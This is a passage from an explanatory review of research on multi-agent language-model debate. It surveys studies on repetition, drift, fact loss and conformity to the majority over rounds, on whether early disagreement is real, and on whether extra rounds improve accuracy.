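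According to Ji, a further round can add new evidence or a new inference, or it can change how strictly the agents judge the evidence they already have. The results fit the second effect better. On one benchmark, the panel rejected more unsupported claims than a single model did, but also more supported ones. The single model was a different version of GPT-5, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of debate. The finding that the second round added little new does not depend on this comparison.

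Models may make nearly the same arguments from the start of an open debate. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by human contributors to 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by models from five companies. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility, but only two of the nine human writers did.

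The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Kim and colleagues used only each model's most representative argument. But an agent in a debate usually writes one answer, which is likely to be typical. If five agents begin with the same argument, they have little to respond to even in their first replies, and using models from different companies does not guarantee more variety.

### What gets lost in long debates

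Agents can also drop useful material. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the background to news stories and moral dilemmas into single facts and marked as important those whose omission could change a reader's judgement. They divided the facts among the agents, gave the agents opposing positions, and checked which facts still appeared in any response after each exchange. The table shows the share of important facts that remained in the news debates in which every agent read every other agent's responses.

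| Exchanges | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.9% | 84.9% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 43.5% | 72.7% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 32.2% | 64.8% | 71.5% |

In a debate about universal basic income, the agents began with specific evidence and conditions but ended with general claims that omitted most of those details.

An agent that never restates a fact will score badly on this test, even though the fact is still in the transcript. People who read the whole debate don't need the repetition, but people who read only the last round and agents that receive only the latest replies do. It is safer to keep the first-round answers and give them to whoever writes the conclusion than to ask agents to repeat themselves.

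*Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) studied debates that get worse as they continue, which it calls *problem drift*. Three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, each with a different expert persona, worked on ten kinds of task for seven rounds, or about six exchanges. After each round, the agents voted on a solution, and the researchers scored it and subtracted the previous round's score. They counted a debate as drifting if the running total of these changes ever fell below zero.

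Drift was most common in writing tasks. It affected 76% of translations, 75% of summaries and 89% of paraphrases, compared with 7% to 21% of debates on the other tasks. Only 8.5% of the translations that drifted returned to their earlier score, compared with 45% of the drifting debates on ethical questions.

An automatic score compared each text with a reference, so a slight rewording could count as drift. The rate of nine in ten for paraphrases therefore does not mean that agents forgot the question that often. On multiple-choice questions, drift was rarer but more serious, because it meant a right answer had become a wrong one. By the seventh round, 38% of the summaries scored higher than after the first round, and 54% scored lower.

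Eight human experts examined excerpts from 170 drifting debates. They most often found a lack of progress (60 cases), which includes repetition, circular discussion and unproductive disagreement. They found poor feedback in 45 cases and a lack of clarity, such as overanalysis or insignificant changes, in 43. An excerpt could have several faults, and the experts found none of the listed faults in 29 excerpts.

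A score can fall only if the answer changes, so repetition alone can't lower it. Becker and colleagues report that the agents first agreed within two rounds in 99% of cases, but the debate continued for seven. They suggest that the agents, with nothing substantial left to discuss, made small changes to an answer they had already accepted, and that some of these changes did harm. This plausibly links repetition to lower scores, but the experts read only debates with drift, and those without it may have been just as repetitive. The agents could also read only the previous round, so they may have repeated some earlier points because they could no longer see them.

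### Conversations of a thousand rounds

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) did the longest runs, described in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. They let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or roles, and did this three times with each of five models. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of the conversation soon stopped changing. On a scale like Ji's, the last 500 rounds were on average only 0.192 away from the first ten.

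Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds, and none reliably widened the range of meaning in the agents' conversations. They changed the randomness of the output, the length of replies, how words were chosen, the agents' memory and how they searched it, the prompts, the number of agents, and the software that ran the conversation. They also mixed different models, used models with weaker safety training, suppressed one model's tendency to agree, interrupted the conversation with random material, and trained a model to vary its output.

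One model used 36 times as many different words at the highest randomness setting as at the lowest, but its range of meaning shrank. The specially trained model's separate runs became less alike, but only because each kept repeating its own nonsense.

A debate of three to ten rounds is shorter than these runs, and its organiser sets the topic. Kong and colleagues measured the text in blocks of ten rounds, so the whole debate would fit inside the first block, and their main results can't show whether anything changed between the second round and the fifth. The distance from the starting point also grew early in the runs before it levelled off, so a short debate would end while the conversation was still moving away from where it began. Staying close to the opening theme is a problem only if nobody chose that theme, and the organiser of a debate about bus fares wants the agents to keep discussing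 bus fares.

One of their comparisons is closer to a debate. They gave models the topics of six open Reddit discussions and matched the length of the human threads, about 20,000 tokens each. The human discussions moved further from their starting points than the models' did. So models seem to explore a given topic less widely than people, at least over texts many times longer than Lai's debates.

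The levelling off also appeared when a single model talked to itself. This suggests that agents' influence on one another doesn't cause all of the repetition, and that models settle into a narrow range of responses whenever they keep reading their own output.

### Too many rounds, or the same prompt each time?

Most debate programs send nearly the same prompt in every round, so repetition could come from the prompt instead of the debate's length. Lai tested this by adding an instruction to introduce at least one new argument, example, causal mechanism, trade-off or effect on some group. The similarity score fell in all six languages with all three embedding models. In English, it fell from about 0.66 to 0.64.

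The judge's grades changed more. Its scores for developing arguments rose by about 0.9 points out of 10 in both English and Chinese, but engagement with the other side and the quality of the final arguments clearly improved only in English. The instruction also made the English debates about a quarter longer without increasing the number of claims, and the judge may have rewarded the extra detail. In a smaller test, a stricter instruction to review the whole debate and restate nothing lowered the English score by 0.03.

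The way the program presents earlier rounds in the prompt also matters, and can make even a short debate useless. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), this happened when agents running on a small Qwen model received every earlier round word for word. By the third round they were answering only "correct" or "identical". The researchers then replaced the earlier rounds with one-line summaries.

In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that agents with identical prompts gradually lose the differences between their first answers. They instead assign each of five agents its own way of thinking, such as logical analysis or analogy. They repeat this instruction in every exchange and show each agent only the two responses least like its own.

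They tested the method by running 15 separate two-exchange debates on each prompt and estimating how many distinct results these produced, from 1 (all the same) to 15 (all completely different). For argumentative essays by Qwen3-8B, ordinary debate scored 1.47, debate between agents given different personas beforehand scored 1.67, and the new method scored 2.24 with no loss of quality. This is evidence that reminders work better than an initial persona, although the method also changed what the agents read. The score measures variety between debates, and variety within a debate could change by a different amount.

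Debate programs can also differ in when agents see one another's responses. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026), three models estimated over two rounds how world events would affect US inflation. In one version, each agent read the responses already given in the same round. In another, each agent read only the responses from the previous round. A third version added a judge that ranked the agents and silenced the lowest-ranked one in the second round.

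Agents that read the current round referred to one another most often, and the version with silencing produced the most agreement between forecasts. Zargari Marandi concludes that interaction trades off against convergence. The evidence for this is thin, because silencing an agent removes its chance to refer to anyone and may also remove an outlying forecast. Between the two versions that silenced nobody, the one with more references also converged slightly more, which is the opposite of a trade-off, though neither difference was statistically significant. After a single exchange, all three versions used a narrower range of words than agents that never read each other.

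Prompts and length therefore both affect how much agents repeat themselves. A better prompt can draw out arguments the models have not yet made, as Lai's instruction seems to have done, but it cannot supply evidence that none of them has. Ji's agents had three different roles and still added little in their second round, because they were working from the same text. On questions about a fixed text, repetition begins with the first exchange, but policy questions have no clear round at which it starts. Lai's debates still contained many new or refined claims after several speeches, even if the judge saw little benefit from them.

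A third exchange is therefore hard to justify if it repeats the same request with no new information, but easier to justify if it sets a different task. In another prompt, Lai asked speakers to find the most important unresolved disagreement and offer a new reason on that point. In a test on ten motions, this prompt made claims less similar to earlier ones in both English and Chinese on Lai's main measure.

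## Does early disagreement show a real difference between the agents?

Asking agents for their most important unresolved disagreement, as Lai did, assumes that they have one. Two agents' answers may differ because the agents start from different premises, have different evidence or weigh values differently. This is *structural disagreement*, and it should persist after the agents try again and read each other's case. But the answers may also differ because one agent made a slip, or because a model undecided between two answers gave a different one in each run.

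Three questions help to tell these cases apart. Would the same agent give a different answer if asked again? Do the agents still disagree after reading each other's arguments? Can someone trace the disagreement to a specific premise, fact or value?

In one invented dispute, two agents multiply 17 by 24. Both work out 17 × 20 = 340, but one adds 68 for 17 × 4 and gets 408, while the other adds 58 and gets 398. In a second invented dispute, two agents advise a regulator on whether to approve a heart drug now or wait a year for another trial. Both accept that approving it now would prevent about 300 deaths and cause about 100. One says to approve it, because fewer people would die. The other says to wait, because a regulator is more to blame for deaths it causes than for deaths it fails to prevent.

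| Test | 17 × 24 | The heart drug |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | The agent that got 398 probably gets 408 | Each agent probably gives the same advice |
| Read the other side | The agent that got 398 finds its slip | Both follow the argument and keep their advice |
| Name the source | A wrong digit that nobody would defend | How much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one |

The stated source of a disagreement still needs to be checked, because a model can cite a respectable value for almost any answer. If blame for deaths explains the cautious agent's advice, that advice should change when the number of deaths caused falls from 100 to, say, one. If it never changes, the stated value is probably not the reason.

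### Asking the same agent again

One set of first answers cannot show whether a disagreement would recur. If two copies of a model each recommend approving a drug in 60% of runs, their first answers will differ in 48% of debates (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though the copies are identical.

Agents can disagree early on even when there is no real difference between them. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions, and the copies disagreed on about a fifth of them. All five had the same prompt, so different premises or evidence can't explain the disagreement. When the researchers asked each copy to reconsider its answer to a disputed question, without showing it the other answers, 37% of the answers changed. On the same benchmark, the figure was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

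An agent that can see its own earlier answer tends to stay with it. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, separate runs of GPT-4o in new conversations gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons. When the model started from an earlier answer, it changed 8.8% of answers if told to answer again and 16.7% if told to reconsider. Asking several times in new conversations is therefore the fairer test of how much an agent's answers vary.

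Using different models doesn't remove the problem. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven companies judge whether pieces of code were correct, then judge the same code again under four conditions. The table covers the 280 pieces with usable verdicts throughout.

| What each model saw before judging again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, for comparison | 43.2% |
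| Invented verdicts, chosen at random | 78.2% |
| Nothing from the other models | 83.6% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Having the models reconsider their judgements without seeing each other's produced about four-fifths as much agreement as a full exchange. Most of the early disagreement therefore came from first judgements that were not yet settled. Seeing the other models' reasons as well as their verdicts added only 4.3 points of agreement over seeing the verdicts alone.

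But these figures leave out many of the hardest cases. In the main run, Shu had to drop more than half of the 600 pieces of code because at least one model's reply was unreadable. The models had split four to three about eight times as often on the dropped pieces as on the rest, so the dropped pieces may well have included lasting disagreements.

Disagreement that disappears when the agents look again can still be a sign that an answer may be wrong. In Shu's main run, the first majority verdict was wrong on 24 pieces of code, and the models were divided on 16 of them. After three exchanges, the majority was wrong on 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. Anyone using disagreement to find doubtful answers should therefore record the first votes before the agents read each other's answers.

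Batra and colleagues found much more lasting disagreement. Among groups that began divided, only about 36% were unanimous after twelve rounds in which each agent reconsidered alone, compared with 94–99% after twelve exchanges. This looks like better evidence of settled differences, but each agent could see its own previous response, which may have made it less likely to change its answer.

Whole debates can vary from run to run as well. In *Modeling Multi-Agent LLM Debates Through Damped Ordinary Differential Equations*, Mascagni, Agosta and colleagues repeated the same 40-round debates about 50 times with small models, on deliberately neutral choices such as left hand or right hand. Debates between Gemma agents ended at more similar positions from run to run than debates between Llama agents. The researchers tracked a running average of each debate's positions, which would steady over time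 even if every reply were random, so the narrowing they saw is only weak evidence that the debates settled. One transcript is not enough to show that two models differ, however many rounds it has.

### Reading the other side

Hao and colleagues also tested what it took to change an agent's answer. Starting from the same first answer, each agent either reconsidered alone, saw only which options its peers had chosen, or saw both their choices and their reasoning. The table sorts all 5,200 answers to disputed questions by the least that was needed to change them.

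| What changed the agent's answer | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Seeing peers' choices | 960 | 18.5% |
| Seeing peers' reasoning as well | 487 | 9.4% |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% |
| Nothing | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Only about a third of the answers survived all three conditions. The 960 changes after seeing bare choices can't be the result of a good argument, because the agents had not read one. The 487 that needed reasoning are better candidates for persuasion, but 166 of them went from right to wrong and 146 from wrong to right. (The rest swapped one wrong answer for another.)

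A further experiment used 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted a peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw only the answer, 78% when the peer added text that resembled reasoning but solved nothing, and 87% when the peer gave a plausible wrong argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much harder to mislead, with rates of 20%, 12% and 37% in the same three conditions. So when a disagreement disappears after one exchange, the agents have not necessarily resolved it.

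These experiments used multiple-choice questions, identical agents and a single exchange. Opinion questions give a very different picture.

### Fifty opinion questions in three tones

Qian ran debates on 50 survey questions with three kinds of team: copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, and a mixed team of Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. In each debate, either two agents took turns for a total of four replies, or three agents took turns for a total of five. Qian set the tone of each reply with a prompt. The friendly prompt was to seek common ground and concede readily, the hostile one was to attack weaknesses and avoid easy agreement, and the neutral one added no instruction.

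With each reply, the agent gave its current answer to the survey question and rated how much it agreed with the message it was replying to. The table shows these ratings for the two-agent debates.

| Team | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Disagreement, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% |
| Same family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 23.0% |
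| Mixed | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 43.7% |

Across all teams of two or three agents, strong agreement ranged from 70.7% to 96.3% in a friendly tone and from 9.5% to 19.3% in a hostile one. The replies themselves changed along with the ratings. An outside model that read the replies without seeing the ratings or the tone gave the same rating in 82% to 92% of cases.

The agents' first and last answers to the survey questions were the same in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. One instruction could therefore make a debate look like agreement or disagreement with almost no effect on what the agents chose, so the amount of disagreement in a transcript is poor evidence of how much the agents actually differ.

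Debates among three agents changed no more answers than debates between two, although they were longer and each agent debated two peers instead of one. This is weak evidence about the value of extra rounds, because three agents shared five replies while two agents shared four, so each agent in the larger debates had fewer turns on average.

The share of unchanged answers is also high partly because the agents agreed from the start. Even without a tone instruction, they mostly reported strong agreement. To test the effect of real opposition, Qian secretly told one agent in a mixed pair to argue against the other's main conclusion. The opposed agents reported disagreement in 76.0% of their replies, up from 25.7% in the ordinary debates, but they changed their option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

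That persistence may come more from agents seeing their own earlier answers in the prompt than from confidence in those answers. Qian found that Qwen had a 45.9% probability of picking the option it had chosen earlier when the prompt contained only the question, and 93.0% when the prompt also contained its earlier answer. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these measurements, which may partly explain the low starting figures.

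The agents changed their reasons more than their answers. In 46 of 55 cases, Qwen went from completely agreeing with its earlier statement to mostly agreeing with it after an objection. Inkling seldom changed how much it agreed.

### Who has already answered

The same effect is stronger in everyday moral dilemmas. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, selected 1,000 stories that had most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Models debated in pairs, each giving one of five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was. They stopped when they agreed or after three exchanges.

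When each model answered before reading the other's answer, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed immediately on 66.1% of the stories, agreed later on 24.5%, and never agreed on 9.4%. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 53.6%, 29.0% and 17.4%. Across the three pairings of these models, between 23% and 38% of the initial disagreements remained after three exchanges. These remaining disagreements may be structural, and there are far more of them than Shu found on code.

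In debates with GPT-4.1, the other model made nearly all the concessions. Against Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six of the 1,000 stories, while Gemini changed its verdict in 41.2%. When Claude and Gemini debated each other, each changed its verdict in about a third. GPT-4.1 may simply have held firmer moral views, but the results changed when the models spoke in turn. When Claude went first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it immediately in nearly 90% of the stories, but when GPT-4.1 went first, only 40% of the debates ended in the first round.

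The same model therefore tended to keep a verdict it had already given, but to adopt another agent's if it had not yet answered. Disagreement can persist because an agent sticks to its first answer, or fail to appear because the agent read another's answer before giving its own. Debates meant to expose differences should start with independent answers. Even then, a disagreement that persists needs an explanation, because the agents may only be sticking to their first answers.

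### Tracing a disagreement to its source

One of Qian's debates shows how an exchange can reveal that explanation. The survey question was whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Terra chose "not a moral issue" and Inkling chose "morally acceptable", though both held that same-sex relationships should meet the same standards as any others. Inkling argued that people ordinarily hear the question as asking whether to condemn gay people and their relationships, so declining to judge would sound evasive. Terra accepted this and changed its answer. One objection and one reply were enough to show that they had disagreed about what the question meant rather than about values.

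Such changes were rare. Qian picked this example at random from 11 similar ones in the sampled debates between two agents in the mixed team. Qian suggests that agents working from the same prompt and similar knowledge seldom raise a consideration the others have missed, and that giving them different information or tools would help more than mixing models. Qian has not yet tested this.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen looked for values behind the verdicts by having another model label each explanation with up to five of 48 values. GPT-4.1's explanations cited personal autonomy and honest communication more often, while the other two models' explanations more often cited empathetic dialogue. The overlap between the two debating models' values grew by 30% to 60% in debates that went from disagreement to agreement, and by 6% to 17% in debates that never reached agreement.

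This fits the idea that the models differed over values, but an agent that adopts a new verdict may also adopt the usual reasons for it. The labels were also rough. When a person and the labelling model labelled the same explanations, their labels overlapped only about as much as the labels for two agreeing agents' explanations. Prompting the models to stress empathy made them mention it 20% to 40% more often, but the debates changed little. If empathy had been deciding the verdicts, the prompt should have changed the debates more.

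*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) uses a prompt designed to draw out the source of a disagreement directly. A model is given two forecasters, one who thinks an event is likely and one who doesn't, and writes a debate between them. The debate lasts three or four exchanges, each more specific about where they differ. The model must then turn each point into a neutral question with two contradictory premises. For the heart drug, the question might be whether a death that a regulator causes counts for more than one it fails to prevent. The prompt sets a new task for each exchange, but one model writes both sides and may invent a disagreement that two separate agents would not have.

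#### When the source is known in advance

Wan and colleagues gave their agents different facts, so the agents had a real difference in evidence to uncover, but they lost much of that evidence, mostly because of the interaction. GPT-4.1 agents discussing news stories dropped about two-thirds of the important facts over three exchanges, but only 19.2% when they wrote for three rounds without reading one another.

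The remaining facts could also mislead. GPT-5 judged that they would give a false picture of the issue in 34% of the news debates and 31% of the ethical ones after one exchange, and in 58% and 65% after three. The later rounds were less useful than the first for understanding why the agents differed.

The agents' positions also converged, which is harder to interpret. The researchers had assigned each agent a yes or a no, so an agent that changed sides may just have dropped its role. The final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly in 59% to 76% of cases. This is some evidence that the agents tend to move towards the model's usual answer, though random answers would match about half the time.

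Wan and colleagues tried two remedies, prompting agents to be stubborn and mixing different models. The stubborn agents kept disagreeing but retained hardly any more facts, so agents can continue to disagree after losing the evidence for their positions. A team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the important facts after three exchanges, against 35.7% for a team of three GPT models. But teams made up only of Gemini or only of Qwen kept more than the mixed team did, so the advantage probably came from using fewer of the weaker GPT models rather than from mixing models.

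### What one or two exchanges bring out

Political debates also tend to converge in a single step. For *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave agents the roles of political figures or of people with a stake in city planning. The agents stated their positions on a scale from −2 to 2, for up to five rounds. One of the researchers' measures, *balance*, is low when positions converge suddenly or swing back and forth:

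balance = (1 − largest narrowing in one round / total narrowing) × (1 − V / (T − 2))

Here narrowing is the fall in the spread (standard deviation) of the agents' positions, *V* is the number of times the spread switches between shrinking and growing, and *T* is the number of rounds. If the spread goes from 1.6 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0, three-quarters of the narrowing happens in the first exchange, and balance is 0.25. In the political debates, balance averaged 0.12 for teams using a single model and 0.20 for mixed teams. Most of the narrowing therefore usually came in one round, unless positions often swung back and forth.

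The researchers combined balance with three other measures: how much agents changed their positions for good reasons, whether they moved towards one another, and whether one agent dominated. They had people choose the better of two debates, 60 times for each subject. The combined score matched their choices 70% to 75% of the time, while the number of rounds matched them 49% to 55% of the time, about as often as guessing. The comparison somewhat favours the combined score, because the researchers told people to judge engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are the qualities it measures. But the results don't support the idea that longer debates are better.

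Such scores can't identify structural disagreement either. The two advisers on the heart drug might understand each other perfectly and still not change their advice. Their score for position change would then be zero, the same as for two agents that ignored each other.

No study seems to have counted how many new points of disagreement agents find in each exchange, so the evidence for the claim that short debates expose structural disagreement is indirect. Part of the claim is also wrong. The agents' first answers show disagreement before any exchange, but much of it is due to chance. On questions with a right answer, one exchange removes most of this chance disagreement, along with some differences that may have been real.

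There is still a good reason to allow a second exchange on questions of policy or value. An agent can object to another's answer in the first exchange, but the other agent can't reply until the second. That reply shows whether the other agent had overlooked something, had read the question differently or rejects the premise. A third exchange might narrow the point further, as it is meant to under the forecasting prompt, but nobody has shown that this happens in ordinary debates.

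Even a well-run debate will miss differences that exist among people but not among the models. In the essays Kim and colleagues compared, the models shared most of their arguments and, on questions with two clear sides, took a strong position less often than people did (63.4% against 76.1%). If every agent recommends approving the heart drug, more exchanges are unlikely to produce the case for waiting unless someone gives one of the agents a reason to make it.

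## Do more rounds bring the group or a judge closer to the truth?

Agents that keep debating nearly always end up agreeing. Their shared answer deserves more trust than their first vote if they agree because they found one another's mistakes, but not if each one followed the majority, which only makes the answer look much better supported.

### Why similar agents settle on the majority view

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, explain mathematically how a majority can take over a debate. In their model, an agent forms an idea of what the question involves, which they call a *concept*, and then writes a reply that fits it. Reading other replies changes which concept seems likely. After an agent has read the question *x* and the replies z₁ to zₙ, its chance of writing a new reply *z* is proportional to

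Σ P(z | θ) P(x | θ) P(θ) ∏ P(zⱼ | θ)

where the sum runs over the concepts θ. Without the final product, this is what the agent would write alone. The product changes the weight of each concept once for every reply, according to how likely that concept was to lead to that reply.

In the earlier puzzle about a small circle rolling around a larger one, the right answer is four turns, but dividing one circumference by the other gives three. Suppose an agent starts out giving the right idea a 70% chance and plain division 30%. Suppose also that a reply of "four" is three times as likely under the right idea as under plain division, and that the reverse holds for "three". If the agent reads two replies of "three" and one of "four", its belief in the right idea falls to 44%. With five replies of "three" and one of "four", it falls below 3%.

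Every reply gets full weight here, as if the agents had made their mistakes independently. But copies of one model probably divide the circumferences for the same reason, so the fifth "three" has as much influence as the first even though it adds almost no evidence.

Estornell and Liu prove that once enough replies share a concept, that concept alone determines what the agents write next. They also prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that a round changes the leading concept falls to zero, so later rounds are pointless in a very large group. Both results describe groups of that size, so we can't use them to predict how quickly three agents settle. They also show that expected accuracy at the end of a debate falls as more agents share a misconception. Adding different models may not help, because their training data overlap.

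The model allows for persuasion, unlike the counting model of Choi and colleagues, in which average belief never changes. If the single reply of "four" explains the extra turn so clearly that it is 100 times as likely to come from the right idea, the agent's belief rises to 96%, despite the two replies of "three".

The researchers also tried three ways of editing the replies between rounds: keeping only the most varied ones, keeping only those closest to the question, and having a model look for misconceptions and refute them. They report that all three improved debates on four benchmarks.

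### Accuracy before and after two exchanges

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn and colleagues tested ten teams of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the much weaker Mistral-7B. For six of the teams, the table gives the accuracy of the vote on the first answers and of the vote after two exchanges. Each score is an average over five samples of 100 questions.

| Team | Commonsense | MMLU | GSM8K |
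|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons. It fell for all ten teams on commonsense questions, for seven on MMLU and for four on school mathematics. Many of the changes are no larger than the standard errors, which are mostly around two points, but the losses of seven points or more are hard to attribute to chance.

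Agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and they gave up right answers more readily in the second exchange than in the first. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not noticeably reduce the switches from right to wrong, and in many cases they became more common.

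This is evidence that a second exchange can do harm, but it is not evidence about the effect of a fifth or a tenth. The experiment also did not control for agents changing their answers just because they were asked again.

### Twelve exchanges, with and without peers

In October 2026, Batra and colleagues compared agents that debated for three exchanges with agents that reflected alone for the same number of rounds. Each team had three copies of one model, either Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. The agents answered 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety, 1,700 of which have a reference answer.

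| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of debate, compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity in debate, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Share settling on the majority's answer, among two-to-one splits that became unanimous | 76% | 73% | 83% |

Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point over the first vote for two of the models, while Llama's half-point gain is too small to distinguish from zero. Llama's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions but fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions, so its average barely changed. These figures cover only questions on which the program could read every agent's answer. Including the rest would have made the gain look like three points, because unreadable first answers count against the first vote.

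*Wrong unanimity* means that all three agents give the same incorrect answer. With Qwen, it happened on 6.6% of questions after reflection and 9.8% after debate. With Llama, the rates were 11.8% and 19.2%. Debate mainly removed dissent and did not create most of these errors, since the majority was right slightly more often than before. After debate, Qwen's majority was wrong on 10.8% of questions, and the agents were unanimous on about nine-tenths of those, so checking for split votes would catch few of the mistakes, as in Shu's experiment.

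A wrong majority was also hard to overturn. When the first vote was wrong, the Qwen and Llama teams ended up unanimous on that answer 76% of the time. Under reflection, the figures were 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

In the longer test, the groups debated 600 of the questions for twelve exchanges. In 70% to 90% of the groups, depending on the model, no agent changed its answer after the first exchange. Answers barely changed between the sixth exchange and the eleventh, though the agents wrote about eight million more tokens. By the end, 94% to 99% of the groups that had begun divided were unanimous.

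Among divided groups whose question had a known answer, 40% to 57% were unanimously wrong after twelve exchanges of debate, depending on the model, compared with 9% to 21% after twelve rounds of reflection. Each percentage is based on only about 45 groups, so the exact values are uncertain, but the rate was higher after debate for all three models.

### How many opinions three agents hold

A vote corrects mistakes only if the voters make different ones. Batra and colleagues measure this with the number of *effective independent voters*:

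n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' results, or how strongly one agent being right on a question goes with another being right on it. If ρ is zero, three agents count as three voters. If ρ is 0.25, they count as 3/1.5 = 2. If ρ is 0.95, they count as 3/2.9, or about 1.03.

After twelve exchanges, the debating agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, out of a possible three, on the questions they had disagreed about. That implies a correlation of about 0.90 to 0.97 among the agents. Agents that reflected alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters.

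Agreement among agents is weaker evidence that an answer is right if they copy each other than if they answer independently. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If they answer independently and all agree, their answer is right 98.5% of the time. If two of them always copy the third, all three always agree, but their answer is right only 80% of the time.

The figures for divided groups overstate the overall loss of independence. Agents that have just disagreed are bound to look fairly independent, but copies of one model share many mistakes even before they debate. Across all the questions with known answers, three agents were equivalent to only 1.27 to 1.62 independent voters after three rounds of reflection, and to 1.07 after three exchanges of debate.

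A low number also doesn't mean that a debate went badly. If all the agents adopted the right answer whenever one of them had it, they would again be right or wrong together, and the number would fall to one. Losing independence is worthwhile if the group becomes much more accurate, but in this study accuracy rose by about a point.

Another experiment in the same study suggests how the agents come to agree. The researchers made agents answer right after reading their peers' responses, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answer, 49% to 65% already gave the new one at that point, compared with 13% to 35% under reflection. Much of the reasoning in later turns therefore defends a choice the agent has already made.

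The agents did respond to arguments. A peer's reasoning, with the final answer removed, moved Qwen about twice as far as the answer alone did. But a persuasive wrong argument can have the same effect as a good one.

### Search results and conference papers

In *Completing Missing Annotation*, two copies of Llama-3.3-70B debate whether a passage supports the answer to a search query, starting from opposite positions. In the first round, each has seen only the other's one-line position, so they can't respond to each other's arguments until the second. In the test of debate length, a third copy decided the passages they still disagreed on.

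That exchange raised accuracy, averaged equally over relevant and irrelevant passages, from 90.0% to 93.3%. Another exchange left it almost unchanged at 93.2%, but the agents made different mistakes. The share of relevant passages they identified correctly fell from 96.7% to 95.7%, while the share of irrelevant ones rose from 90.0% to 90.8%. In a test set of 212 relevant and 488 irrelevant passages, that means they missed about two more relevant ones and correctly rejected about four more irrelevant ones.

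The extra exchange slightly increased the number of right answers. But it made the system slightly worse at its purpose, which is to find relevant passages that earlier assessors had missed. The five-round debates described earlier showed the same drift towards wrongly dismissing ambiguous passages.

In a larger and more recent test, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different companies review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences (December 2026 study, described in Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20*, 2026). When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but matched human ratings no better. All eight models together agreed with independent human ratings only about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

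Wei and colleagues also asked nine models to accept or reject each paper from its reviews. All nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conferences had based their decisions on them. Human ratings are also an imperfect measure of a paper's quality, so the models may still have moved closer to the truth even though they moved no closer to those ratings.

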